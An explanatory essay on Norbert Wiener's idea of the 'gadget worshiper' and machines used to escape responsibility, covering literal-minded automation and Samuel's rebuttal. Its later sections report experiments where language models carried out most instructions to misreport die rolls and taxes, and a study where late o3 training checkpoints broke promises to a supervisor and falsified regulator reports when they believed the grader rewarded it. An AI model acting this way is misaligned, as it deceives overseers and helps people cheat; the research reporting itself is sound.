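# Norbert Wiener's "gadget worshiper": the 1964 term, its argument and its later use

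## Wiener, cybernetics and the book

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced the term "gadget worshiper" in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a 95-page book about machines and religion. He applied it to engineers, and organizers of engineering, who admire machines for lacking human limits and use them to avoid responsibility. Wiener discusses the term only briefly, but it rests on ideas he had worked on for two decades about how machines carry out orders and correct their own errors, and what the people who command them owe to everyone else.

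### Norbert Wiener

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy. His father, who taught Slavic languages at Harvard, educated him largely at home. He graduated from Tufts College at fourteen, earned a doctorate at Harvard at eighteen, and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919 until the end of his career. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he made his reputation in pure mathematics with inventions such as the "Wiener measure", the first rigorous way to describe the collective behavior of wiggly curves, but unlike most pure mathematicians he did not think practical problems beneath him.

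During the Second World War, Wiener worked on fire control, the problem of aiming an anti-aircraft gun at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives, and developed a mathematical theory of prediction for it. After the war he refused to do any more military work. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for a guided missile project, he refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that to provide scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act". Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), recalls that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues saw him as an eccentric at best, except when he was doing mathematics.

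Wiener did not oppose gadgets. He helped develop a glove that would let deaf people feel speech through their fingers, and in his last book he described his group's work on artificial hands controlled by the muscles left in the forearm. He wrote that he knew gadget worshipers best from his own world.

### Cybernetics and feedback

In 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which named the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *The Human Use of Human Beings* is the version for general readers, without the mathematics. Its basic idea is the message. Someone who gives an order sends a message and looks for a signal of compliance in return. Wiener argued that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different, and that whether the signal passes through a machine or another person is irrelevant to the person in command.

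He meant this as a point about the theory of control, and in the first edition he called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". But a manager could easily conclude from the equivalence that a machine will do as well as a subordinate, or better, and the gadget worshiper Wiener described in 1964 is delighted to reach that conclusion.

Feedback is the control of a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance. Wiener's example is an elevator. The outside door should open only when the elevator is actually there, because an elevator that is due may have been held up, and a passenger would step into an empty shaft. A heavy gun also needs feedback. In cold weather the grease stiffens and the gun lags behind its orders, so engineers add a device that measures the lag and gives the gun an extra push in proportion. If the push is too hard, the gun swings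 past its mark and may oscillate more and more widely. People use feedback too. A driver pulls the car to the left when it drifts to the right, rather than following a fixed list of commands worked out from a mental picture of the road. In each case, information about the result arrives in time to act on it.

### A machine that learns

A learning machine goes beyond this simple kind of feedback by correcting its own method as well as its actions. In the 1964 book, Wiener considers any system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. He says such a system learns if it adjusts its rule to score better on a criterion of merit, meaning a test of how well the system performs.

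Games fit the definition, since winning is the test. Wiener's main example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described in 1959. At each turn, the program scores every legal move using a few rules of thumb that human players also use, such as how many squares a side commands, how freely its pieces can move and how many pieces it has. It multiplies each of these figures by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total.

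A program with fixed weights has what Wiener calls a rigid personality. An opponent who finds its weak point has found it for all time. So the machine also keeps a record of past games and, between games, turns to a different job: it examines which weightings went with winning and which with losing, and revises the weights. In Wiener's illustration, the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces stand at 9:4:4 and might instead have been 10:3:2. (The figures are his own, and he does not report them as Samuel's settings.) Two invented moves show how much such a change can matter:

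| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 9:4:4 | Score at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 17 |

With its new weights, the machine plays A instead of B in the same position and under the same rules, though no programmer has told it to switch.

After a day or so of this training, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a long time. By his own account, Samuel was no checkers expert, and he was able to win again after some further instruction and practice. Wiener, whose warnings about automation Samuel had disputed in print, concluded that a designer in one sense builds everything into the machine but need not foresee all of its new habits. He reasoned that Samuel should have won without difficulty if he had foreseen them.

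Wiener thought the method would spread to any activity with a clear, objective test of success. He compared activities without such a test to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, so winning has no meaning and nobody can learn a successful policy. War and business lie somewhere between checkers and the Queen's croquet. They resemble games, and Wiener suspected that planners were already reducing them to formal rules, including rules for when to start a nuclear war.

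### The making and plan of the book

Wiener presented the material in lectures at Yale in January 1962 and at a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. He then rewrote it completely, and signed the preface in Sandwich, New Hampshire, on August 30, 1963. The M.I.T. Press published the book in 1964. Wiener died in Stockholm on March 18 of that year, and in 1965 the book won a National Book Award in the science, philosophy and religion category. The Golem of the title is the clay figure that, in legend, a rabbi of Prague brought to life with incantations. Wiener calls the machine its modern counterpart.

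The book's eight chapters are numbered but untitled. They cover three topics: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and machines that work with people. Wiener discusses Samuel's program in chapter II and reproduction in chapters III and IV, where he advises readers who dislike difficult material to skip ahead.

What he means by reproduction is the copying of a machine's behavior. Take an electrical device whose inner workings nobody knows, a "black box", and feed it random noise. Given long enough, random noise will come close to any signal whatever, so the device's response to noise contains, in principle, its response to everything. Now set beside it a collection of simple devices with known behavior and feed them the same noise. Write B for the output of the black box and W₁, W₂ and so on for the outputs of the known devices. Wiener chooses these so that the product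 of two different outputs averages zero over time, while the square of any one of them averages one. Then the average of B × Wₙ is a number cₙ, which measures how much of device n there is in the black box, and

B ≈ c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …

When the dials on the known devices are set to these values and the devices' outputs are added together, the assembly behaves like the original, as closely as the number of devices and the precision of the engineering allow. The measurements can set the dials directly, so no one has to turn them by hand.

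Wiener offered this as an existence proof, and denied that living things reproduce in the same way. The machine reproduces only in a rather weak sense, because somebody has to supply a blank machine that can take on any pattern. He replied that genes also need suitable material around them, on which they impose their own form.

Chapter VI discusses how people and machines can work together. For translation, Wiener proposed that a machine produce many candidate sentences and an expert human translator criticize them and choose among them. He wanted medical machines to pick out evidence for a doctor without completing the diagnosis. Chapter VII discusses society, mostly the reasons to distrust mathematical economics.

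### Worship, simony and sorcery

Wiener brought religion into his argument by analogy. He declined to argue about an all-powerful and all-knowing God, since he took such superlatives to be expressions of reverence or loose ways of describing very great power and knowledge. "Knowledge is a fact, power is a fact, worship is a fact," he wrote, and people can investigate all three without first accepting a theology. He linked knowledge with communication and power with control, which meant cybernetics could study both.

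Samuel's checkers program illustrates the method. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a game against God, who made him. If God is strictly omnipotent, the game is a sham. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. Samuel lost at checkers to his own program, which is evidence that a limited creator can. Wiener treated worship in the same way, as a kind of human conduct that need not be directed at God, so an engineer can be guilty of worshiping a machine.

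Wiener opens Chapter V with sorcery, remarking that two hundred years earlier, a scholar who claimed to make machines that learn or multiply would have faced the Inquisition. He then uses the Black Mass to ask why sorcery was considered wicked. The sorcerer and the orthodox Christian agree that a priest's consecration of the bread is a real miracle, that only an ordained priest can perform it, and that the consecrated bread can work further wonders. They differ over how to use this power. The sorcerer wants it for personal advantage, and that is the sin, much more than any obscene ceremony. Simony, a related offense, is the buying and selling of church offices and the supernatural powers that go with them. It is named after Simon Magus, who in the Bible tries to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter. Wiener has some sympathy for Simon's puzzlement at being refused, and says that inventors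 meet the same puzzlement when they decline to sell to a captain of industry.

Wiener then turns to his own time. He says the powers of automation are not supernatural, but seem to the man in the street to be beyond the ordinary course of nature. He proposes the name "Simony or Sorcery" for the sin of using them for personal profit or nuclear war. This definition is loose, because the words about personal profit, taken literally, would condemn most of the computer industry, and he does not explain how ordinary business differs from sorcery. His more general wording, the use of great powers for base purposes, is easier to defend and does not depend on belief in God.

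Wiener introduces the gadget worshiper directly afterward, on page 53. He first grants that the study of automata is a legitimate part of human curiosity. However, he considers some motives for automation "sinful in themselves", and the gadget worshiper is his example of them. The term returns on page 73, in chapter VI, where Wiener recommends giving people the tasks that suit people and computers the tasks that suit computers. He places this policy equally far from two extremes, the gadget worshiper and the man who sees only blasphemy in any mechanical aid to thought.

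### The idol of 1950

Wiener used the religious image as early as 1950, in a lecture on automation at the New York Academy of Medicine, part of a public series that the radio station WNYC broadcast. "The idol is the gadget," he said, and he complained of very great engineers who never thought beyond building it to how it would fit into human society. Marcos Sueiro Bal, the senior archivist at New York Public Radio, who quotes the remark, wonders whether it was aimed at Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. That is a guess, and Wiener spoke of engineers in the plural. By Sueiro Bal's account, the lecture ran from anti-aircraft gunnery through automatic safety systems to "gadget worshiping", a phrase that may be the archivist's rather than Wiener's. It closed with the monkey's paw, a wish-granting charm from a horror story that Wiener used again in 1964. The printed version is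 probably "Men, Machines, and the World About", a 1954 essay that Wardrip-Fruin and Montfort reprint in *The New Media Reader* among the early texts of computing.

Wiener makes similar complaints throughout *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He ends the first edition by attacking the American "worship of know-how as opposed to know-what", meaning the worship of skill in reaching goals over judgment about which goals to have. In the 1954 edition he gives the example of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man had no particular interest in the music but an overwhelming interest in the mechanism. Wiener calls this an estimable attitude in a second-year high-school student. But he also writes in this edition that, after two meetings with business managers, he was glad to find many of them aware that the new machines should be used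 for human benefit, rather than for profit and "the worship of the machine as a new brazen calf".

The engineer with the player piano is narrow, but he does not seek power over anyone. The gadget worshiper's darker traits appear elsewhere in the book. In the first edition, Wiener criticized organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to many "Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". In the 1954 edition, he warned that anyone who throws responsibility onto a machine will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He counted as a machine any bureau, army or corporation that uses people as cogs and levers.

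## What Wiener meant by a gadget worshiper

On pages 53 to 55 of *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener applies the name "gadget worshiper" to a "particular type of engineer and organizer of engineering". An organizer of engineering directs technical work or decides what it will be for, as a factory owner does, or a general who commissions a weapon. The term does not cover people who only use machines, however much they trust them.

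### Power and meek subordinates

Gadget worshipers flourish under free enterprise, the system Wiener knew best, but he insists that they also exist under communism, with different slogans but the same search for power. The passage is therefore hard to read as an attack on capitalism, even though his definition of sorcery, a page earlier, mentions personal profit.

Wiener writes that many of the "devoted priests of power" are impatient with human limitations, above all with people's being undependable and unpredictable. He says such a man can be recognized by the subordinates he chooses, who are meek, self-effacing and wholly at his disposal. They work hard but show little initiative, and they are usually ineffective once they stop serving as limbs for his brain.

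The master already wants obedience when he learns that a machine can take over some of his subordinates' work, and "he is delighted". The machine is quick and efficient, never talks back and needs no personal consideration. Wiener compares it to the artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and to the Slave of the Lamp in the Aladdin story, who never asks for a day off or a television set in his quarters. The Slave of the Lamp also appeals to a master whose plans are morally doubtful, since the slave will never reprove him, even with a questioning glance.

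Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* includes a related complaint Wiener had made elsewhere, that people with a power complex find "the mechanization of man" a simple way to realize their ambitions. He probably meant that such people make others work like machines. The man Wiener described in 1964 has already done this to his staff, and replacing them with real machines is a small further step.

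### The two motives

Wiener gives two motives for the gadget worshiper's attachment to machines. One is admiration for their freedom from human limits of speed and accuracy. Wiener shares this admiration, so it can hardly be a sin in itself. On page 71 he writes that a digital computer can do in a day what would take a team of human calculators a year, and with very few blunders. The fault seems to lie in the gadget worshiper's view of people, whose slowness and unreliability annoy him because they get in the way of his plans. An engineer who admires a fast machine and also values a colleague who argues with her would not be a gadget worshiper.

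The other motive is the wish to avoid personal responsibility for a "dangerous or disastrous decision". Wiener says people may place that responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a mechanical device that they cannot fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity". He is sure this motive plays a very considerable role, but admits that it is harder to establish in any concrete case. Someone who hands a decision to a machine to escape blame will say that the machine is faster and more accurate, and that may well be true.

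The wish for power conflicts with the wish to avoid blame, since a man with both wants results to depend on him but wants everyone to believe that they do not. An obedient machine that nobody else understands would satisfy both wishes by letting him control the outcome without answering for it. But Wiener does not say whether a gadget worshiper must have both motives. His paragraph on responsibility comes between his portrait of the master with meek subordinates and his account of the master's delight in machines, yet most of the people in that paragraph are not masters.

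### Lots, orders and blank cartridges

Wiener's examples of avoiding responsibility differ more than he acknowledges. They are castaways who draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, Adolf Eichmann's defense at his trial, the blank cartridges in a firing squad, and the official who will push the button in the next atomic war.

Eichmann fits the description best. He organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and in 1961 he told a court in Jerusalem that he had followed orders. He had real authority and used it, but blamed his superiors.

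The firing squad is a less clear example. If one rifle in eight holds a blank, each soldier can tell himself there is a one-in-eight chance that he fired no bullet, though the prisoner still dies. This eases the consciences of the soldiers, who did not order the execution and probably did not choose to include the blank, but the officer who gave the order is as responsible as he would be without it.

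The castaways are the weakest example, because drawing lots may be the fairest thing they can do. If they have agreed that one of them must die to save the others, a lottery gives everyone the same chance and stops the strong from killing the weak. They are still responsible for the decision to kill, which they made before drawing lots. A lottery becomes evasive when it hides a decision that somebody could have made on better grounds, or did not need to make at all. Wiener also gives an example from old stories of magic that shows this better. A man freely vows to sacrifice the first living creature he sees after returning safely from a dangerous undertaking, which leaves the choice of victim to chance.

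Wiener's only example of someone who might plausibly hide behind a machine is the official at the nuclear button. Wiener predicts that this official, whichever side he represents, will "unquestionably" salve his conscience in this way. Since none of the examples is a real person blaming a real machine, Wiener's claim about machines rests on their likeness to other things that people have blamed.

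### Two other mistakes about machines

On page 63 Wiener criticizes "gadget-minded people", who imagine that a highly automated world will demand less ingenuity and spare them difficult thinking, a belief he calls "palpably false". Someone with no interest in power can make this mistake about how much thought machines require. The gadget worshiper, by contrast, wants a machine because it obeys him, and he may know exactly how much work it takes.

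Wiener compares each attitude to wanting a different kind of slave. Gadget-minded people want one who does their thinking for them, like the Greek philosopher a rich Roman might own. The gadget worshiper wants one like the Slave of the Lamp, who carries out orders and has no opinion about them. One person could want both, though a slave who thought like a philosopher might object to his orders.

The man on page 73 makes the opposite error and sees only blasphemy and degradation in any mechanical aid to thought. Wiener argues against this attitude from chapter I, where he mocks the taboo on mentioning living beings and machines in the same breath. On page 47 he adds that rejecting an analogy without showing that it is unimportant is as dangerous as asserting one on insufficient evidence. A critic who calls everybody with a computer a gadget worshiper is close to the error of the man on page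 73 and has lost the distinction Wiener wanted to draw.

### Hard cases

Suppose an official decides which defendants to release before trial. She adopts a risk score, a number that software computes from each defendant's record, so that she can point to the score if someone she releases commits a murder. Her reason closely matches Wiener's description, since she cannot fully understand the software and other people presume it to be objective. She did not build it, but she chose it and put it into use, which makes her an organizer of engineering in a modest sense. But she may not care about its speed, and she may treat her staff well.

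She is plainly a gadget worshiper if avoiding responsibility is enough, but not if the term requires both motives. The looser reading seems better, because Wiener introduced the term to pick out bad motives for automation, and hers is the one he illustrates most fully. A colleague in the next county would not be a gadget worshiper if he bought the same software because it predicts better than he does, published its error rate and took personal responsibility for every release. Since both offices would run the same program, an outsider would need other evidence to tell the officials' motives apart, such as whether each would still want the score if officials had to answer for their decisions by name.

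A man who believes whatever a chatbot tells him is not a gadget worshiper in Wiener's sense, because he commands nobody and is not trying to escape blame. Later writers often stretch the term to cover people like him. He is gadget-minded if he hopes to give up thinking, and credulous if he only takes the chatbot for a good encyclopedia. He would be a gadget worshiper if he managed a warehouse, asked the chatbot whom to dismiss and told the workers that the system had chosen them.

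The mathematicians who accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are a harder case, because they rely on machines for something that none of them yet fully understands. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge released no version for people to read (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This looks much like trusting a device that one cannot fully understand.

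But the mathematicians did not simply presume that the device was objective. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement is the right one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the example as a well-formed statement, but it is false because it does not require the numbers to be positive, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

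Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, some of which outsiders had written in other programming languages. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that relying on a single program is risky, and that a bug in one checker will hopefully not be in another. His own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

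The mathematicians also took responsibility. The communities certified the proof in their own name and gave their reasons, so anyone who found an error would know whom to ask. They kept working on the proof after certifying it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports his own successful checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. By November 22 he had also posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, that still gives thirteen steps without proof. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians who do this are neither gadget worshipers nor gadget-minded. A mathematician would be gadget-minded if they accepted the proof and were relieved that nobody would have to understand it.

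### Evidence on avoiding responsibility

Others were worrying about responsibility at about the same time as Wiener. In November 1962 the electrical engineer David L. Johnson and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler published an article in *Science* that took up Wiener's 1960 warning that computers might be getting out of hand. They argued that people turn to computers where they feel uneasy about their own performance and would like a neat solution, and that people are tempted to accept the output without qualification because of its "aura of respectability". History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reproduces the article's introduction and conclusions.

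Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?* in *Fortune*, adds that Johnson and Kobler thought the computer strengthened a current tendency to "escape from responsibility". One misuse he reports is planning a highway's route by a routine calculation of physical factors, which may leave out the ugliness the road creates. But a planner who doubts his own judgment isn't necessarily evading responsibility. He may sincerely believe that the computer has found the better route, in which case he is making an honest mistake.

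Burck replied that the case was one-sided and rested on supposition rather than experience, though he granted that the warnings had a point. He argued that most computers belonged to businesses, and that a firm that handed over responsibility to a machine would be very vulnerable to smart competitors.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that firms will make stupid decisions, but a poor one to Wiener's worry, because competition does not punish a manager who makes a profitable decision and lets a machine take the blame. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rent-setting program that its sellers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and that led to unlawful price fixing. Firms that fix prices together have less to fear from competitors. A government with nuclear weapons also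 does not face the kind of competition Burck had in mind.

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, whereas Johnson, Kobler and Burck had none to argue about. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

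| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

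The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories. The experiment is good evidence that people ask for more cheating when they can do so without spelling it out.

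Köbis and colleagues explain that vague instructions let people cheat without having to see themselves as dishonest. Wiener expected something similar of his official, who wants to salve his conscience. But there are reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Participants who wrote explicit rules did not have that excuse, yet they still cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers.

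Their second study bears more directly on why people turn to machines. Of its 801 participants, a control group of 205 reported their own rolls, and the rest could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half of those with the choice delegated, whichever method was on offer. The researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions could be vague, as one would expect if people sought out machines to escape responsibility. Those who delegated cheated at much the same rates as in the first study. People seem to have taken advantage of the vague methods when they had them, without seeking them out. The participants were playing for cents and were ordinary people rather than engineers or organizers, so the result cannot show how common Wiener's type is.

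It is also unclear how much it matters that the agent is a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English for both human and machine agents, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more. In a fourth, participants had to declare earnings taxed at 35%, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

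Earlier work also shows people using human go-betweens for selfish ends. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing out money tended to choose agents who would give the least away. The 2022 paper's own result is that delegating to artificial agents can make people behave better toward a group, which is a reason not to treat dishonesty as the natural result of handing a task to a machine.

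The experiments most strongly support Wiener's point about the subordinate who never talks back. When instructed to cheat fully, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions, even though refusing cost them money. AI language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the exact rates may be out of date. The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

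## Why an obedient machine is dangerous

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents who refused to cheat frustrated the people instructing them. A subordinate who objects can also save his master from a mistake. That benefit is more important to Wiener's argument on pages 55 to 69 of *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he warns that sorcery sooner or later harms the sorcerer.

Wiener's argument starts from the gadget worshiper's wish for a subordinate that never talks back. Such a machine does what its master asked for, which may not be what he meant, because people seldom state their aims in full. Normally he would see the difference partway through and change course, but if he cannot inspect the machine until it has finished, he finds out too late. This can happen even when the machine works properly and has no aims of its own.

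### Getting what was asked for

Wiener illustrates the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. An old soldier brings home from India a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His host takes it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the host's son works arrives with news that the son has died in an accident there. The company admits no responsibility but offers the parents £200. They wish their son back, and that night they hear a knock at the door and know that he has returned as a ghost. They use the last wish to send him away.

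Wiener calls magic "singularly literal-minded" because it grants what people ask for, even if they intended or should have asked for something else. He expects automation to be literal-minded in the same way, especially when the machines can learn.

The story is an imperfect illustration of his point. According to the soldier, a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so its purpose is to punish. There are many harmless ways to come by £200, and nothing in particular would lead an indifferent machine to a fatal one. Harm becomes likely when a machine searches for the highest possible score and something left out of its orders competes with something in them.

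An invented war game shows how this works. A machine must choose between two plans:

| Plan | Enemy losses | Own survivors | Score for enemy losses only | Score with one point per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

If only enemy losses score, the machine picks plan A, which earns ten more points than plan B but wipes out its own side. B wins only if each survivor is worth more than a sixth of a point, so a bonus of one point per survivor is enough to reverse the choice. Anything the programmers still leave out of the score has no effect on the choice. With the one-point bonus, a third plan with 90 enemy losses and 61 survivors would beat B by a point even if it poisoned a neutral country.

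Wiener made the same point without numbers. He doubted that anyone could write a good definition of victory for a nuclear war. There were no experts, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, and people could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralization that would follow. He thought planners would tend to underestimate this secondary damage, because a low estimate could make them look patriotic, while concluding that war had become senseless would put generals and admirals out of work and deprive the missile companies of an ideal market. He predicted that many of them would ask for victory without specifying what must be kept safe, like the father in "The Monkey's Paw" who wished for £200 without mentioning his son.

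People have only a partial view of their own purposes in peacetime as well. Wiener argues that they used to get away with this because they lacked the technical means to do much harm. Growing more food is a safe aim where hunger is the great threat, but it leads to overproduction and waste once there is plenty.

A human subordinate often fills such gaps unasked. Burck reports the psychologist Ulric Neisser's remark that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated. Even the most obedient clerk would know that his employer did not want to lose a son. A gap in the instructions is therefore not enough to make a servant follow them literally. Wiener's argument also depends on the machine lacking this background knowledge or not acting on it.

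### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener writes that when people pursue a goal themselves, "the feedback goes through us", and they can turn back before it is too late. They lose that chance if the feedback stays inside a machine until the machine reaches the final goal.

Wiener (1960) had already explained, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, why people might lose control even of a machine they could watch. He adapted the article, published in *Science*, from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. It opens by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which leads them to conclude that its makers can always step in. Wiener grants that people can probably eventually understand any machine they build, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after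 it is relevant".

Learning makes the delay worse. Samuel's checkers program already revised how it weighed moves, and a machine could also judge which past games are still relevant, since styles of play change. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many such levels of judgment engineers could build. He thought such programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

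An off switch helps only if the person beside it knows when to use it. Wiener compares paralysis with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand up because he no longer gets signals from them about his position. Similarly, the owner of an automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can stop it whenever he likes. He may still go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

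Wiener then gives the warning that later writers on AI have often quoted. Anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" must be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. Wiener asks for this certainty when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. People can give a less exact purpose to a slow machine that they understand and can stop.

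The article also compares machines with slaves. A slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient. Wiener says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. He mentioned the same two qualities in another 1960 text, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes. He does not prove that they conflict, and an intelligent assistant might be willing to take orders. But the gadget worshiper still faces a dilemma, because a servant needs judgment to fill the gaps in an order, and a master who will not tolerate that judgment will have his orders carried out too literally.

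### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's chief evidence, replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960 (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He argued that it has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

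Samuel had some grounds for complaint. Wiener had written that the catastrophe the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw, in which machines come to dominate mankind, was drawing nearer. His literal-minded agents of magic also included a genie who has vowed to kill the man who frees him, but that story is about malice.

Wiener's main argument, however, does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory has none, and every unsold bottle results from its owner's instructions. Samuel's word "subsidiary" obscures the problem, because an intention can follow strictly from what a programmer specified and still be one he would immediately reject. For example, sacrificing every survivor in the war game is subsidiary to maximizing enemy losses.

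Samuel's account of losing to his checkers program even supports Wiener's argument. According to Burck, Samuel insisted in 1964 that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. A person who needs years to follow an analysis can't correct it while the machine is acting on it.

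Samuel returned to the subject long after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on a calmer paper that Wiener had written around 1952. He says that in later years Wiener developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel was right about the record so far, since no machine had started a nuclear war and computers had done a great deal of good. But this was a mild test of Wiener's fears because, by Samuel's own account, computers had mostly stored and processed information, and the automatic factory Wiener imagined was still not fully realized.

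The same comments quote a passage from Wiener's earlier paper that weakens the 1960 reply. Wiener had written that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will, so he and Samuel had agreed about the will all along.

### Models that learned to please the grader

Recent research on language models tests both men's claims harder. Engineers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader's score is the criterion of merit in Wiener's sense. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training leads a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The researchers, who work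 at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied saved copies, or checkpoints, from one training run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to develop capabilities and included no safety training.

The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' wishes. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding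 task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The switch in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, Højmark and colleagues again found a small gap early in training and a large one later.

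To check whether later checkpoints were simply more easily swayed by documents of any kind, the researchers ran the same procedure on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for the pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

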